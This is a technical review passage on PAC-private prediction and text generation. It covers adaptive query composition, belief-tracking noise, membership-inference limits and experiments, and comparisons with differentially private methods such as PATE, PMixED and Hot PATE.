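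On a third task, predicting which credit card customers will default, joint tuning raised accuracy from 53% to 60% at 2⁻¹⁰ nats. Both figures are below the 78% that comes from predicting that nobody will default, since only 22% of the customers do. The credit results also need caution because the model without privacy scored 100%, whereas other classifiers usually reach about 82% on these data.

The same comparison gives different results for the two most stable datasets of Zhu and colleagues. In Bank Marketing, about 89% of the clients did not buy the product on offer, so always answering "no" is almost as accurate as the private model, which is right 90.3% of the time. Part of the agreement there may arise because one answer is nearly always right. On Census Income, a constant answer is right only about 76% of the time and the private model 85.8%, so the models agree on predictions that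 are more accurate than a constant answer.

For two-class tasks on a very tight budget, a simple formula shows what joint tuning should aim for. Disputed inputs become coin flips, so the accuracy of the released labels is

½ + ½ · (share unanimously right − share unanimously wrong).

The difference in brackets is 81 points for Bank Marketing, 72 for Census Income and 38 for IMDb. Zhu and colleagues chose their decision trees' settings for accuracy before noise is added, so a curator who chose settings to maximise this difference instead might get better answers at the same privacy budget. But measuring the difference requires models trained on many subsets, so the settings would depend on the whole pool, and the privacy guarantee does not cover what the settings reveal about that pool.

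## Does agreement still pay when many hostile questions are asked?

The noise rule of the first view limits how much one answer leaks. But a prediction service may give millions of answers from the same secret subset, and a hostile user can choose each question after studying the earlier answers. They would look for inputs on which models trained on the subsets that still seem possible give different predictions.

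The curator can't solve this by drawing a new subset for every answer. People want to know whether the service ever used their record. If each draw includes a record with probability one half, ten draws include it at least once with probability 99.9%. An attacker who always guesses "used" would be right almost every time without reading any answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep one secret subset for the life of the service.

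### Why noise for one answer is too small

Xiao and Devadas proved that if the user has to fix all the questions in advance, T answers with a budget of b nats each leak at most bT nats in total. The noise in each answer is independent of the noise in the others, so two answers together can't reveal more about the subset than the sum of what each reveals alone.

This no longer holds when the second question depends on the first answer. For a secret S and answers R₁ and R₂, the total leak is

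I(S; R₁, R₂) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁).

The last term is the leak to someone who has already seen R₁. The noise rule limits only I(S; R₂), the leak to someone who has seen nothing.

At a budget of 2⁻⁸ nats, the rule gives a 127–1 vote noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. But if earlier answers have left the attacker with only two candidate subsets, one of which belongs to the dissenting model, the vote is 1–1 for this attacker, and staying within the budget would take a standard deviation of 8.0. With the smaller noise, the answer leaks about 0.11 nats, nearly thirty times the budget. A question fixed in advance would rarely separate the last two candidates, but an attacker who chooses the question at that point can make sure it does.

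A similar problem arises in statistics when analysts query one dataset repeatedly and end up with findings that hold only for that dataset. Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, trace the harm to the covariance between a new query's behaviour and what past answers revealed about the data. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) matched the noise to each query's variance in this setting years before PAC privacy. Its method measures the variance within the sample and adds a minimum amount of noise even when that variance is zero.

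The first repair for PAC privacy came from Xiao (2024), in *Automated and Provable Privatization for Black-Box Processing*, a doctoral thesis at MIT. The curator sets two limits on each answer: b for an attacker who has seen nothing, and a larger limit b′ for the worst belief that any attacker could hold. The bound on the total leak after t answers is then

B_t = B_{t−1} + min(b′, b + b′ · √(2B_{t−1})).

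If the curator adds enough noise to bring b′ down to b, the total grows linearly with the number of answers, but the noise has to allow for the worst belief, which loses much of the benefit of stability. If b′ is much larger than b, the bound soon grows with the square of the number of answers, so doubling them uses about four times the budget.

### Noise that follows the attacker's knowledge

Zhu and colleagues avoid this choice by having the curator track what a perfect attacker would believe at each moment:

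1. Before the service opens, the curator forms 128 subsets with each record in 64 of them, trains a model on each subset, and picks one subset at random as the secret.
2. The curator gives every subset a probability of 1/128, which is the attacker's belief before any answers.
3. When a question arrives, the curator runs all 128 models and computes the covariance of their votes, weighting each vote by the current probability of its subset.
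4. The curator sets the noise from this weighted covariance and the budget b, adds it to the secret model's vote, and releases the class with the highest noisy value.
5. The curator updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by how likely the noisy vote would have been if that subset were the secret, and rescales them so that they add up to 1.

If R_t is the noisy vote, M_t(s) the vote of the model trained on subset s, and Σ_t the covariance of the noise, the last step is

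P_t(s) ∝ P_{t−1}(s) · exp(−½ · (R_t − M_t(s))ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ (R_t − M_t(s))).

The rule is simpler when each output is a single number. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to database queries, setting the noise variance to the output's variance under the current belief, divided by 2b.

Suppose the first question splits the models 64–64 at a budget of 2⁻⁸ nats, and the noisy vote lands one standard deviation from the midpoint, toward label A. Each subset whose model voted for A becomes about 19% more likely relative to each subset whose model voted for B. The subsets whose models voted for A now have 54% of the total probability, and the curator uses these weights for the next question.

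In the earlier example, the weighted vote would be an even split, so the curator would set the noise at 8.0 instead of 1.4. Tracking can also reduce the noise. Once an attacker has practically ruled out every subset whose model votes for B, they learn almost nothing new from an answer of A, so it needs little noise.

The curator updates the belief using the whole noisy vote, but users see only the top class. The noise therefore protects against an attacker who knows more than any real user could learn from the answers.

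### Why the leaks now add up

The proof applies the chain rule to the whole exchange, which splits the total leak into one term for each question and one for each answer, given everything that came before. The question terms are zero because a user can base a question on the secret only through earlier answers.

Zhu and colleagues prove by induction that the curator's probabilities always equal those of an ideal attacker who has seen the same exchange. The curator sets the noise using these probabilities, so the next answer leaks at most b nats, whatever the exchange so far. Each answer's average leakage over all possible exchanges is therefore also at most b nats, and T answers leak at most bT nats in total, however the user chooses the questions.

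The proof assumes that the attacker learns about the secret only from the service, so it doesn't cover the attackers with outside knowledge discussed under the third view.

With b = 2⁻³² and a million answers, the total leak B is about 0.000233 nats. When B is small, the limit on membership inference is close to 0.5 + √(B/2). Here that is 0.5 + 0.0108, which matches the 51.08% reported by Zhu and colleagues. The table gives their limits for other budgets.

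| Budget per answer | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers | 1 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ | 54.4% | 91.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 50.3% | 52.8% | 76.9% | 100% |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 50.02% | 50.17% | 51.73% | 67.09% |
| 2⁻³² | 50.00% | 50.01% | 50.11% | 51.08% |

A privacy budget that looks strict for one answer can be too loose for a service that gives many. At 2⁻⁸ nats per answer, an attacker could be right up to 91% of the time after a hundred answers. At 2⁻³² nats, the limit on the attacker's accuracy reaches 73.1% only after about 477 million answers, more than many services ever give.

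Tracking matters less in the 128-subset scheme than the contrast with the earlier repair suggests. An attacker can raise the probability of a subset from 1/128 to at most 1, so the variance of the votes in any direction can grow by a factor of at most 128. Even without tracking, then, no answer could leak more than 128b. With b = 2⁻³² and b′ = 128b, Xiao's formula gives a limit of about 52.2% after a million answers, not far above the 51.08% limit with tracking. After a hundred million answers, however, the limit with tracking is about 61%, while Xiao's formula no longer rules out perfect inference.

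### Why accuracy levels off

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off once the labels on disputed inputs are practically random. Cutting the budget from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³² nats, a factor of 65,536, lowers accuracy only from 87.90% to 87.79%.

The curator still adds no noise to its answer when all 128 models agree on an input, even if it tracks the attacker's belief. The weighted covariance is then zero whatever the weights are, so no sequence of earlier questions can change this.

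Unanimity therefore keeps its benefit under hostile questions, but near-agreement may lose it. At 2⁻⁸, the noise needed for a 127–1 vote stays modest only while the dissenting model's subset remains unlikely. If an attacker's questions make that subset more likely, the noise on this input grows for everyone, because the curator keeps one belief for all users. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on test images sent in random order, so they didn't test how much accuracy honest users would lose this way. At 2⁻³² the effect should be negligible, since a million answers barely change the belief.

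Agreement preserves accuracy in this scheme but doesn't reduce how much of the budget is used, because the curator counts b nats for every answer, including unanimous ones that leak nothing. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which extends the method to text, does the same. A curator could count zero nats for unanimous answers without weakening the guarantee about the secret subset, because the 128 votes are the same whichever subset is secret. Ordinary users would then get many more answers from the same budget. But a hostile user would ask only disputed questions, so the curator couldn't promise any more answers in advance.

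### How well an attack did

Zhu and colleagues also attacked their own system on CIFAR-10. Their attacker knows all 128 subsets and models and updates the same probabilities as the curator. To decide whether a record is in the secret subset, the attacker adds up the probabilities of the 64 subsets that contain it and guesses "member" if the sum exceeds one half. No other rule based on the same answers is right more often.

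In each of 1,000 trials, the attacker asked up to a million questions about images picked at random from the pool, then guessed the membership of every record.

| Budget per answer | Limit, 100,000 answers | Measured, 100,000 answers | Limit, 1 million answers | Measured, 1 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹² | 100% | 74.17% | 100% | 100% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 100% | 53.02% | 100% | 64.86% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 71.48% | 50.75% | 100% | 52.49% |
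| 2⁻²⁴ | 55.45% | 50.09% | 67.09% | 50.47% |
| 2⁻²⁸ | 51.36% | 49.96% | 54.31% | 50.00% |
| 2⁻³² | 50.34% | 50.05% | 51.08% | 49.85% |

The measured rates are far below the limits. With a budget of 2⁻¹² nats per answer, the attacker needed about 600,000 answers to identify every member. By then the curator had counted 146 nats of possible leakage, although 4.85 nats are enough to single out one of 128 subsets. Most answers to the random questions must have leaked much less than the budget allowed.

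These results are weak evidence of how much a hostile user could learn, because the attacker drew the right conclusions from badly chosen questions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were not the best possible and that finding the best sequence is computationally intractable. They suggest that specially altered inputs might extract more information.

Even a simple strategy would do much better against an exposed record. Suppose the 64 models trained on a record give one label for it, and the other 64 give another. An attacker asks about this record a million times and bases the guess on the label returned more often. At 2⁻²⁴ nats, the attacker would guess correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the random questions and a limit of 67%. At 2⁻³² nats, the figure would be about 50.7%, close to the limit of 51.08%. The curator could store the first answer and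 repeat it, but the attacker might get around this by changing the image slightly each time.

The theorem is therefore much better evidence of protection than the experiment. A curator who chose a looser privacy budget because of the low measured rates would be relying on users to ask harmless questions.

### A student trained on the private labels

Because any privacy budget eventually runs out, Zhu and colleagues serve unlimited queries by training a student on private labels, as PATE does. They took 210,000 images from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and had the private service label them with a budget of 2⁻³² nats each. The total leak is at most 0.0000489 nats, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 50.49%. Further queries to the student leak nothing more about the private data, and the curator can even publish its weights.

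At first, only 58.66% of the labels were correct, because these images come from a different source than the 128 models' training images. The researchers therefore filtered the labels. They know the covariance of the noise, so they can test whether a noisy vote could plausibly have come from a different class. They keep a label only if the test rejects every other class, so a label that the noise has changed has at most a 1% chance of passing.

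The filter kept 40.14% of the images, and more than 95% of their labels were correct. With such a tight privacy budget, the filter in effect selects the images on which all the models agree. Unanimous labels carry no noise and always pass, while disputed labels carry so much noise that hardly any pass.

The student correctly classified 64.01% of CIFAR-10 test images after 5,000 questions to the service, 81.34% after 20,000 and 91.86% after all 210,000. Its final accuracy is four percentage points higher than that of the private service that supplied the labels, and recovers about half of the accuracy lost to noise. The student learns from clean, mostly unanimous labels and can then apply what it learnt to images on which the 128 models disagree. It also gives identical inputs identical answers, which removes the unfairness of random labels, though its own mistakes may still fall mostly on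 unusual cases.

The method needs plenty of unlabelled public data that resemble the private data. Zhu and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10 because they knew of no suitable public data for their other five tasks. They compare the student with a network that other researchers had trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and then adapted to CIFAR-10 with differential privacy. That network reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1. The student is less accurate, but it needs no public labels and has a much tighter limit on membership inference, equivalent to ε ≈ 0.02.

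### Against differentially private prediction

Zhu and colleagues compared their service with a differentially private one built like PATE. For this baseline, they split the data into 25 to 500 disjoint parts, trained a model on each, and added Gaussian noise to the vote counts. They let the baseline use whichever number of models worked best, without counting the privacy loss from that choice. They concluded that a PATE-like service is better suited to labelling a limited dataset than to answering many queries.

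By a rough calculation, the curator would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 5,300 votes to every count to give a million answers at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Even if all 500 models agreed, their label would then beat a single rival label only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

Zhu and colleagues left out of the baseline the consensus accounting that makes PATE efficient, which counts a much smaller privacy loss when the vote is clear. Its total depends on the votes, and they wanted a guarantee that the curator can state before the first question. This is a fair requirement for a public service, but it greatly affects the result. With 250 teachers and the noise used in the second view's example, a million unanimous answers would give an ε of only about 5 under consensus accounting, compared with over 8,000 under ordinary accounting at the same order.

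A hostile user who asked only questions that split the models almost evenly would use up the same ε of 5 after about 500 answers. PATE can refuse most such questions, but checking each question also uses some of the privacy budget. Consensus accounting therefore helps most when users are cooperative or when the curator chooses the questions, as when training a student model.

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) presents a differentially private method for handling longer series of questions. Its voting procedure uses up privacy budget only when the vote is close to even. The method protects privacy even when users adapt their questions, but its accuracy is guaranteed only if the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. The paper also proves that a service that answers questions indefinitely using only its original training data needs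 as much data as publishing a private model would. For some simple classification problems, no amount is enough. The paper's method avoids this limit by also learning from users' questions, so it has to protect those as well.

*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) gives a way to limit the number of close votes even when the questions are hostile. When a vote is close, the curator answers with a random label and from then on restricts the models to rules that fit this answer. With probability one half, this rules out at least half of the ways the remaining rules could label the whole series of questions. After a limited number of close votes, all the remaining rules agree on every later question.

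The data needed for T questions then grows with a power of log T, rather than with √T, as under ordinary accounting. Going from a thousand questions to a million multiplies √T by about 32 but only doubles log T. For general classes of rules, however, the user has to choose all the questions in advance, even though the curator sees them one at a time. For users who adapt their questions to earlier answers, Yan's proof covers only classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. With d features, it requires on the order of d^5.5 · log T examples, ignoring smaller factors, and assumes that some such classifier labels every record correctly.

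Yan's result shows that a differentially private service can benefit from agreement and still set its privacy guarantee in advance, which the baseline of Zhu and colleagues did not do. But nobody has shown how to do this for neural networks with adaptive users, so a stronger practical baseline may not yet exist.

### Against differentially private training

The other option is to add the noise during training. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can affect each training step and adds noise to the combined update. The finished model is then private, and answering any number of questions with it causes no further privacy loss.

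van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, compared the two options and found that private training often gave better predictions than methods designed for private prediction. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, DP-SGD overtook a vote among 16 models after only about five answers. On handwritten digits with δ = 0, a private training method for linear models overtook a vote among 256 models after about 80 answers. Neither option did well on CIFAR-10. Even at ε = 5, the best private network was at least 30% less accurate than the same network without privacy, which reached 86.6%.

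van der Maaten and Hannun think the main reason was crude accounting, which charged the same for every answer, and they suggest accounting like PATE's as a remedy. So their result shows the weakness of private prediction that ignores agreement, and doesn't settle how well it could do otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues report figures that support the opposite conclusion. The best published results they cite for networks trained from scratch with differential privacy are 72.32% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 43.33% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 3. Their service reaches about 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% on CIFAR-100 at 2⁻³² nats. It could give 477 million answers before its limit on membership inference rose to the level implied by ε = 1, and more than two billion before it rose to the level implied by ε = 3.

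These comparisons equate the two methods only on their limits on membership inference, and a later section explains what that leaves out. The methods also protect against different attackers. DP-SGD protects the weights, so the owner can publish the model or have it stolen without exposing the training records beyond the stated ε. The PAC-private service has to keep all 128 models and the choice of subset secret. Anyone who obtains the secret model's weights can compare them with models trained on the 128 known subsets and immediately identify the subset. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for prediction services, not as a replacement for DP-SGD when the owner wants to release a model.

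### The cost of 128 models

The curator has to train and store 128 models and run all of them for every question. For the CIFAR-10 network, this means storing 4.7 billion parameters, compared with 36.5 million for an ordinary service. With enough hardware, the models can run in parallel, so users hardly wait any longer, but the total computation is still 128 times as large. Setting the noise and updating the probabilities takes little time by comparison.

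Battiston and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation for databases. Their system computes totals, counts and averages for 64 subsets in a single pass over the data. Each bit of a scrambled customer number determines whether the customer belongs to one of the subsets. A query takes about twice as long as usual. This works because it is easy to keep a total for each subset while reading the records once, but nobody can train 64 neural networks this way.

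A curator could use fewer models, since the limits on membership inference hold for any even number of subsets. Fewer models would take less computing to train and would tend to be unanimous more often, so accuracy should rise. Zhu and colleagues chose 128 subsets to keep the chance of guessing the whole secret subset below 1%. With 16, a blind guess would succeed 6% of the time, and an attacker could identify the secret subset after learning fewer people's membership from other sources.

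## Does the link hold for generated text?

A classifier answers a question with one label, while a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a separate release, so a 500-token reply uses as much privacy budget as 500 classifications. The million answers that Zhu and colleagues could give at 2⁻³² nats each would be enough for only 2,000 such replies.

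Each generated token also becomes part of the input for the next one. The composition proof already covers this dependence. The size of the vocabulary is a bigger obstacle. GPT-2, an early language model that most of these experiments use, chooses among 50,257 tokens, and noise across that many entries can drown out any vote.

The last difficulty is that language models usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their computed probabilities, because always taking the likeliest token tends to produce repetitive text. Suppose 128 identical models each give "but" and "however" a probability of one half. If each model draws its own token, the vote will be close to 64–64, but the split contains no information about the models' training data. A curator who set the noise level by this vote would be adding noise to hide the randomness of the draw.

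### Falling back on a public model

*Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) avoids adding noise by mixing the predictions of models trained on private text with those of a public model. It divides the private text into parts, keeping each person's text within one part, and splits each part into halves. It then fine-tunes (continues training) a copy of the public model on each half.

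For every new token, the curator compares the two models from each part. If h and h′ are their next-token probabilities and h₀ the public model's, the curator finds the largest weight λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the divergence between

λh + (1 − λ)h₀ and λh′ + (1 − λ)h₀

within a set limit. When the two models agree, λ is 1 and their predictions count in full. When one of them has memorised something that the other never saw, λ falls towards 0 and the public model takes over. The curator averages the weights and predictions over all parts and draws the token from the result.

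Agreement also reduces the privacy loss that the curator records. For each part, the curator calculates how much the released probabilities would have changed without it and deducts that amount from the part's budget. Once any part has used up its budget, the public model answers everything.

Ginart and colleagues report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia articles, the public model scored 37.5, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 20.0. SubMix reached 26.9 over 1,024 tokens, achieving about 60% of that improvement. With the same nominal privacy loss, adding noise to an ensemble's average prediction or to PATE's vote counts did not beat the public model even for a single token.

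The guarantee behind these figures is weak. The stated ε of 2 is a Rényi value of order 2, which corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 13.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The point at which SubMix stops using the private models also depends on the private text, so it can leak a little information about that text, although Ginart and colleagues bound this leak.

Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, wanted a privacy guarantee that the curator could state in advance. Their system, PMixED, fine-tunes one model on each of N disjoint parts of the private data. It moves each model's next-token probabilities towards the public model's until the divergence between them is within a fixed limit, then averages the adjusted probabilities and samples a token from the average. The curator divides the total privacy loss equally among a planned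 number of tokens, so the models must be moved closer to the public model when more tokens are planned.

PMixED compares each private model with the public one and does not check whether the private models agree with each other. If every model fine-tuned on hospital notes gives the same abbreviation a high probability, and the public model gives it a low one, PMixED suppresses the abbreviation just as it would suppress one patient's name. With 80 models, ε = 8 and 1,024 tokens, PMixED still lowered perplexity from 38.63 to 31.95. This was about half of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning and slightly better than the result of differentially private training.

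*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), by the same three researchers, again takes agreement between the models into account. Their new version, AdaPMixED, measures how much the averaged probabilities would change if any one model were missing, and bases each token's privacy loss on the largest such change. When the models agree, removing one changes almost nothing, so the token adds very little to the total loss. Over 9,728 tokens, this accounting, together with less mixing-in of the public model's predictions, cut ε from 4.4 to 0.96 and perplexity from 38.1 to 31.4. Over 99,840 tokens, ε came to 5.25, and perplexity was about 2.5 points lower than for private training at ε = 8. As with PATE, this ε depends on the private data, so the curator would have to add noise to it before publishing it.

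### When many answers are right

Both systems draw one token from the average of the models' probabilities, which doesn't show whether the models agree. A token may have an average probability of 1% because every model gives it 1%, or because one model in a hundred gives it 100% and the rest give it 0%. The difference matters for privacy because a token that only one model predicts may be a secret from one person's record.

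*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two cases by making the teachers share their random numbers. In ordinary PATE, each teacher would draw its own token, so a hundred equally good answers would each get about 1% of the votes and none could pass a privacy threshold. In the shared version, the curator draws one random number u_j from an exponential distribution for every token j in the vocabulary. Each teacher then votes for the token with the largest p_j/u_j, where p_j is the probability that the teacher gives token j.

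Each teacher still chooses each token with the probability it gives that token, but teachers with identical probabilities now always make the same choice. Two teachers choose the same token with probability (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between them (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens). At a distance of 0.05, they agree 90% of the time. A token that every teacher gives a 1% probability now gets all the votes in about 1% of draws, while a token that only one teacher favours never gets more than one vote.

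Sharing the random numbers does not weaken differential privacy, because each record still affects only one teacher and each teacher still has one vote. Under accounting like PATE's, the larger margins can reduce the recorded privacy loss.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3-8B 10,000 prompts about an invented planet where some numbers are edible. Each prompt listed the same hundred edible numbers in a different order, plus one private number of its own, and asked for an example. The leading number usually received more than 25% of the votes when the draws shared random numbers, while no number received more than about 3% when the draws were independent. With shared random numbers, the curator could require 2,000 votes for a token and still pass on a fifth of the models' probability, compared with at most 250 votes under independent draws.

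Another experiment generated synthetic instructions with 512 teachers, each a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with ten private instructions in its prompt. At one point in the text where many continuations were possible, independent draws never gave any token more than about 17% of the votes, but shared draws gave a majority to a variety of tokens on different draws.

Much of the work from 2025 also generates synthetic records from prompts that contain private examples. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) does this to protect the documents that a model looks up before answering. The curator limits the score each private example can give to any token, adds up the scores and draws a token at random from the total. The random draw replaces added noise. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly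 combines next-token probabilities from disjoint subsets.

The limit on the scores protects every example equally, so agreement between examples does not lower ε. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) puts similar examples in the same batch and takes the median of their scores. When the other scores are close together, one example can hardly move the median, so the curator can calculate a smaller ε afterwards from the actual scores. The text was at least as good as with averaging. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) limits how much sensitive words in a prompt can affect the output, but it does not protect training records.

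### One hundred and twenty-eight adapters

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mina Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Amir Keyvan Khandani apply the 128-subset scheme to text. Their pool contains 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 planted records. They keep the public GPT-2-small fixed and train a set of extra weights, called an adapter, on each subset. Each adapter has about 0.6 million parameters, compared with 124 million in the public model.

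For each token, the curator proceeds as follows:

1. The public model picks the 200 likeliest tokens as candidates.
2. Each of the 128 adapted models votes for one candidate.
3. As in classification, the curator adds noise to the secret model's vote, and only among tokens that received a vote.
4. The curator releases the token with the highest noisy value and adds it to the text.

The candidate list is public, so using it leaks nothing. It contains the adapted models' most likely token 98.6% of the time, but it excludes about 11% of their total probability, which slightly narrows the text they can generate by sampling.

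The researchers tested two ways of voting. In greedy decoding, each model votes for its most likely token. In the other, the models sample with shared random numbers. Each token gets a random number, which every model adds to that token's log-probability before voting for the token with the highest total. Hot PATE uses mathematically the same method. The random numbers do not depend on the secret, so the leakage limit still holds.

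With greedy decoding, all 128 models agreed at 83.4% of 65,053 positions in unseen articles, and they rarely chose more than two different tokens at any one position. With shared sampling, they agreed about 83% of the time. Because the models' probabilities differ, no way of coordinating the draws could have raised average agreement above about 88%.

Much of this agreement probably comes from the public model. The adapters change it only slightly, and fine-tuning on all the articles raised its accuracy by less than six points. The models might therefore agree less often on text that differs more from public writing, such as clinical notes. Sharing layers trained on the private pool would break the privacy guarantee, but sharing the public model does not, because its training did not use the pool as private data.

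The next table shows how often each system produced the real text's next token, given the tokens before it. Sampling scores lower because a random draw often picks a reasonable token other than the one the writer used.

| System | Greedy decoding | Shared sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 38.16% | 25.56% |
| One model fine-tuned on all the articles | 43.92% | 31.49% |
| Secret model without noise | 42.81% | 30.68% |
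| Secret model with noise at 2⁻³² nats per token | 42.44% | 30.57% |
| Share of the fine-tuning gain that remains | 74.3% | 84.4% |

Most of the loss comes from training on half the articles. The noise accounts for 0.37 and 0.12 points, both within the margin of error. In all six of Zhu and colleagues' classification tasks, the noise caused a larger loss than the smaller training set did.

The noise does change the text, but in a test with shared sampling it changed tokens only where the models disagreed. Tightening the budget from 2⁻⁴ to 2⁻³² nats raised the share of tokens changed at those positions from 26% to 52%. Accuracy hardly fell, because the models were seldom right there anyway. At 70% of the disputed positions, no model voted for the real next token. At the rest, the majority was right only 52% of the time, so a random choice among the votes did almost as well.

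This makes next-token accuracy a lenient measure. A film review has one correct label, while a sentence can continue in many ways, and the test doesn't measure how much harm a random choice does when the token is part of a name, a dose or a step in an argument. The evidence also comes from one corpus, one set of 128 subsets and one small model from 2019. A larger model might be right more often on disputed tokens and lose more accuracy from the noise.

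Adapters do greatly reduce the computing resources the scheme needs. On one graphics processor, the 128 models together took 30 milliseconds per token, about five times as long as a single model, and the privacy calculations added less than 1%.

### Measured leakage and charged leakage

Because there were only 128 possible secrets, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could estimate the leakage without relying on an attack. They ran 100 sessions of 4,096 tokens at each of three per-token budgets and measured how far an ideal attacker's uncertainty about the subset fell, on average. At 2⁻¹⁶ nats per token, the session's budget was 0.0625 nats and the measured leakage was 0.0108 nats, or 17.3% of the budget. The other two budgets gave 17.2% and 17.3%.

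In separate tests with shared sampling, the models disagreed at 16.1% to 17.4% of positions. The obvious explanation is that unanimous tokens leak nothing, while disputed tokens leak almost the full amount the curator counts against the privacy budget. The noise rule predicts this when the budget is tight, where the Gaussian bound is nearly exact. But the researchers call the match suggestive rather than proof of the cause, because they didn't record which tokens were unanimous in the 4,096-token sessions. They also measured the leak from the full noisy votes, so the released tokens alone may have leaked less.

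If the explanation is right, a curator who counted no privacy loss for unanimous tokens could release almost six times as much text within the same privacy budget. The researchers still count a fixed loss for each token because they have not proved a composition rule for a loss that varies with the votes. They also warn that if the loss did vary, a user who could predict the shared random numbers might choose prompts to influence it.

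*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves such a rule for fine-tuning. At each step, the curator moves the model's weights a little in a random direction, then the opposite way, and records with a plus or minus sign which move gives a lower average loss on each of 128 subsets. If all the signs agree, the curator updates the model accordingly and uses none of the privacy budget, which leaves more for later steps. If they disagree, the curator adds noise to the secret subset's sign.

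In the strictest version, the curator follows the majority on disputed steps. The majority is the same whichever subset is secret, so the finished model reveals nothing about the choice of subset and can generate any amount of text without further leakage. The model still depends on the whole pool, which the guarantee treats as known. On tests of sentiment and question answering, models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters scored within two points of models tuned by the same method without privacy. That method uses only trial changes to the weights, so the result doesn't show how far the models fell short of ordinary fine-tuning.

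### Repetition looks like privacy

A low measured leak can also be a sign of bad text. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 often gets stuck repeating the same phrase. Once the phrase is in the text, every adapted model predicts that it will continue, whatever subset the model was trained on. The models then agree, so the curator adds no noise.

In the greedy runs at 2⁻⁸ nats, unanimity rose from about 83% in passages of 16 tokens to 89% at 64 tokens and 96% at 256. In the longest passages, about 83% of three-token sequences were repeats. The public model and the ordinary fine-tuned model repeated themselves just as much, so the privacy method did not cause the repetition. But anyone who judged the method by these passages would conclude that privacy gets easier to achieve as the text gets longer.

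Shared sampling cut repetition to about 5%, the same as in human writing, while unanimity stayed at about 83% in passages of 64 tokens. The text was still somewhat less natural than text sampled without privacy, with a perplexity 11 to 16% higher under a separate language model.

Sampling can also produce false agreement. Raising the temperature makes sampling more random, and at a very high temperature the shared random numbers would outweigh the models' own probabilities. All the models would then choose the same token, but that choice would depend little on the private articles.

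### The comparison with PMixED

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their PAC-private system with PMixED on the same articles. They set both so that no attacker could guess membership correctly more than 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1 for PMixED and a total of 0.111 nats for the PAC-private system. The table gives next-token accuracy with sampling. The public model scored 24.4%.

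| Tokens released | PAC-private accuracy | PMixED accuracy | Gain kept, PAC-private | Gain kept, PMixED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.9% | 26.4% | 98% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 30.9% | 25.1% | 98% | 19% |
| 1 million | 30.9% | 24.5% | 98% | 3% |

The PMixED figures use the more generous of two ways to convert its budget. Under the conversion in its official software, PMixED keeps 33% of the gain at 100 tokens and 0.9% at a million. To protect the data as the planned amount of text grows, PMixED uses fewer private models for each token. At a million tokens, the public model alone produces 85% of the tokens under the generous conversion and 98% under the official one.

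The last two columns compare each method with its own non-private ensemble, so the 98% leaves out the accuracy lost by training on half the articles. PMixED also had too little data to work well. Its designers used 80 models, but here that would have left only about 26 articles per model, so the researchers stopped at 32 models. PMixED did best with the largest number of models in almost every setting, which suggests that a bigger corpus would help it. The researchers wrote their own version of PMixED and checked that it improved on the public model, but the corpus was too small to reproduce the published results.

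The two guarantees also differ in strength. PMixED protects a whole part of the data at once, even in the worst case, while the PAC-private system hides which of 128 known subsets was chosen at random. AdaPMixED would have been the fairest comparison for studying agreement, because it also counts less privacy loss when models agree, but the researchers did not test it.

### The planted text

The 16 planted records were meant to show what happens when models memorise a secret, but the adapters did not memorise them, even when a record contained the secret 64 times. In a separate trial with larger adapters and up to 4,096 repetitions, the secret never became the most likely token.

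Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani therefore forced the memorisation. For each of two planted records, they made the 64 models whose subsets contained it vote for the secret token whenever the matching prompt appeared. They then measured the membership advantage, which is how much more often the service produced the token when the secret subset contained the record than when it didn't. Each measured figure below comes from 2,000 trials and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The last column gives the advantage that the noise rule predicts if the other 64 models all agree on a different token.

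| Budget for the token | Greedy decoding, two records | Shared sampling, two records | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100, 100 | 99.9, 100 | 100 |
| 2⁻⁴ | 28.1, 26.0 | 28.1, 26.1 | 28 |
| 2⁻⁸ | 9.2, 12.0 | 5.8, 10.9 | 7 |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | −0.3, 0.6 | −1.7, −0.7 | 0.4 |

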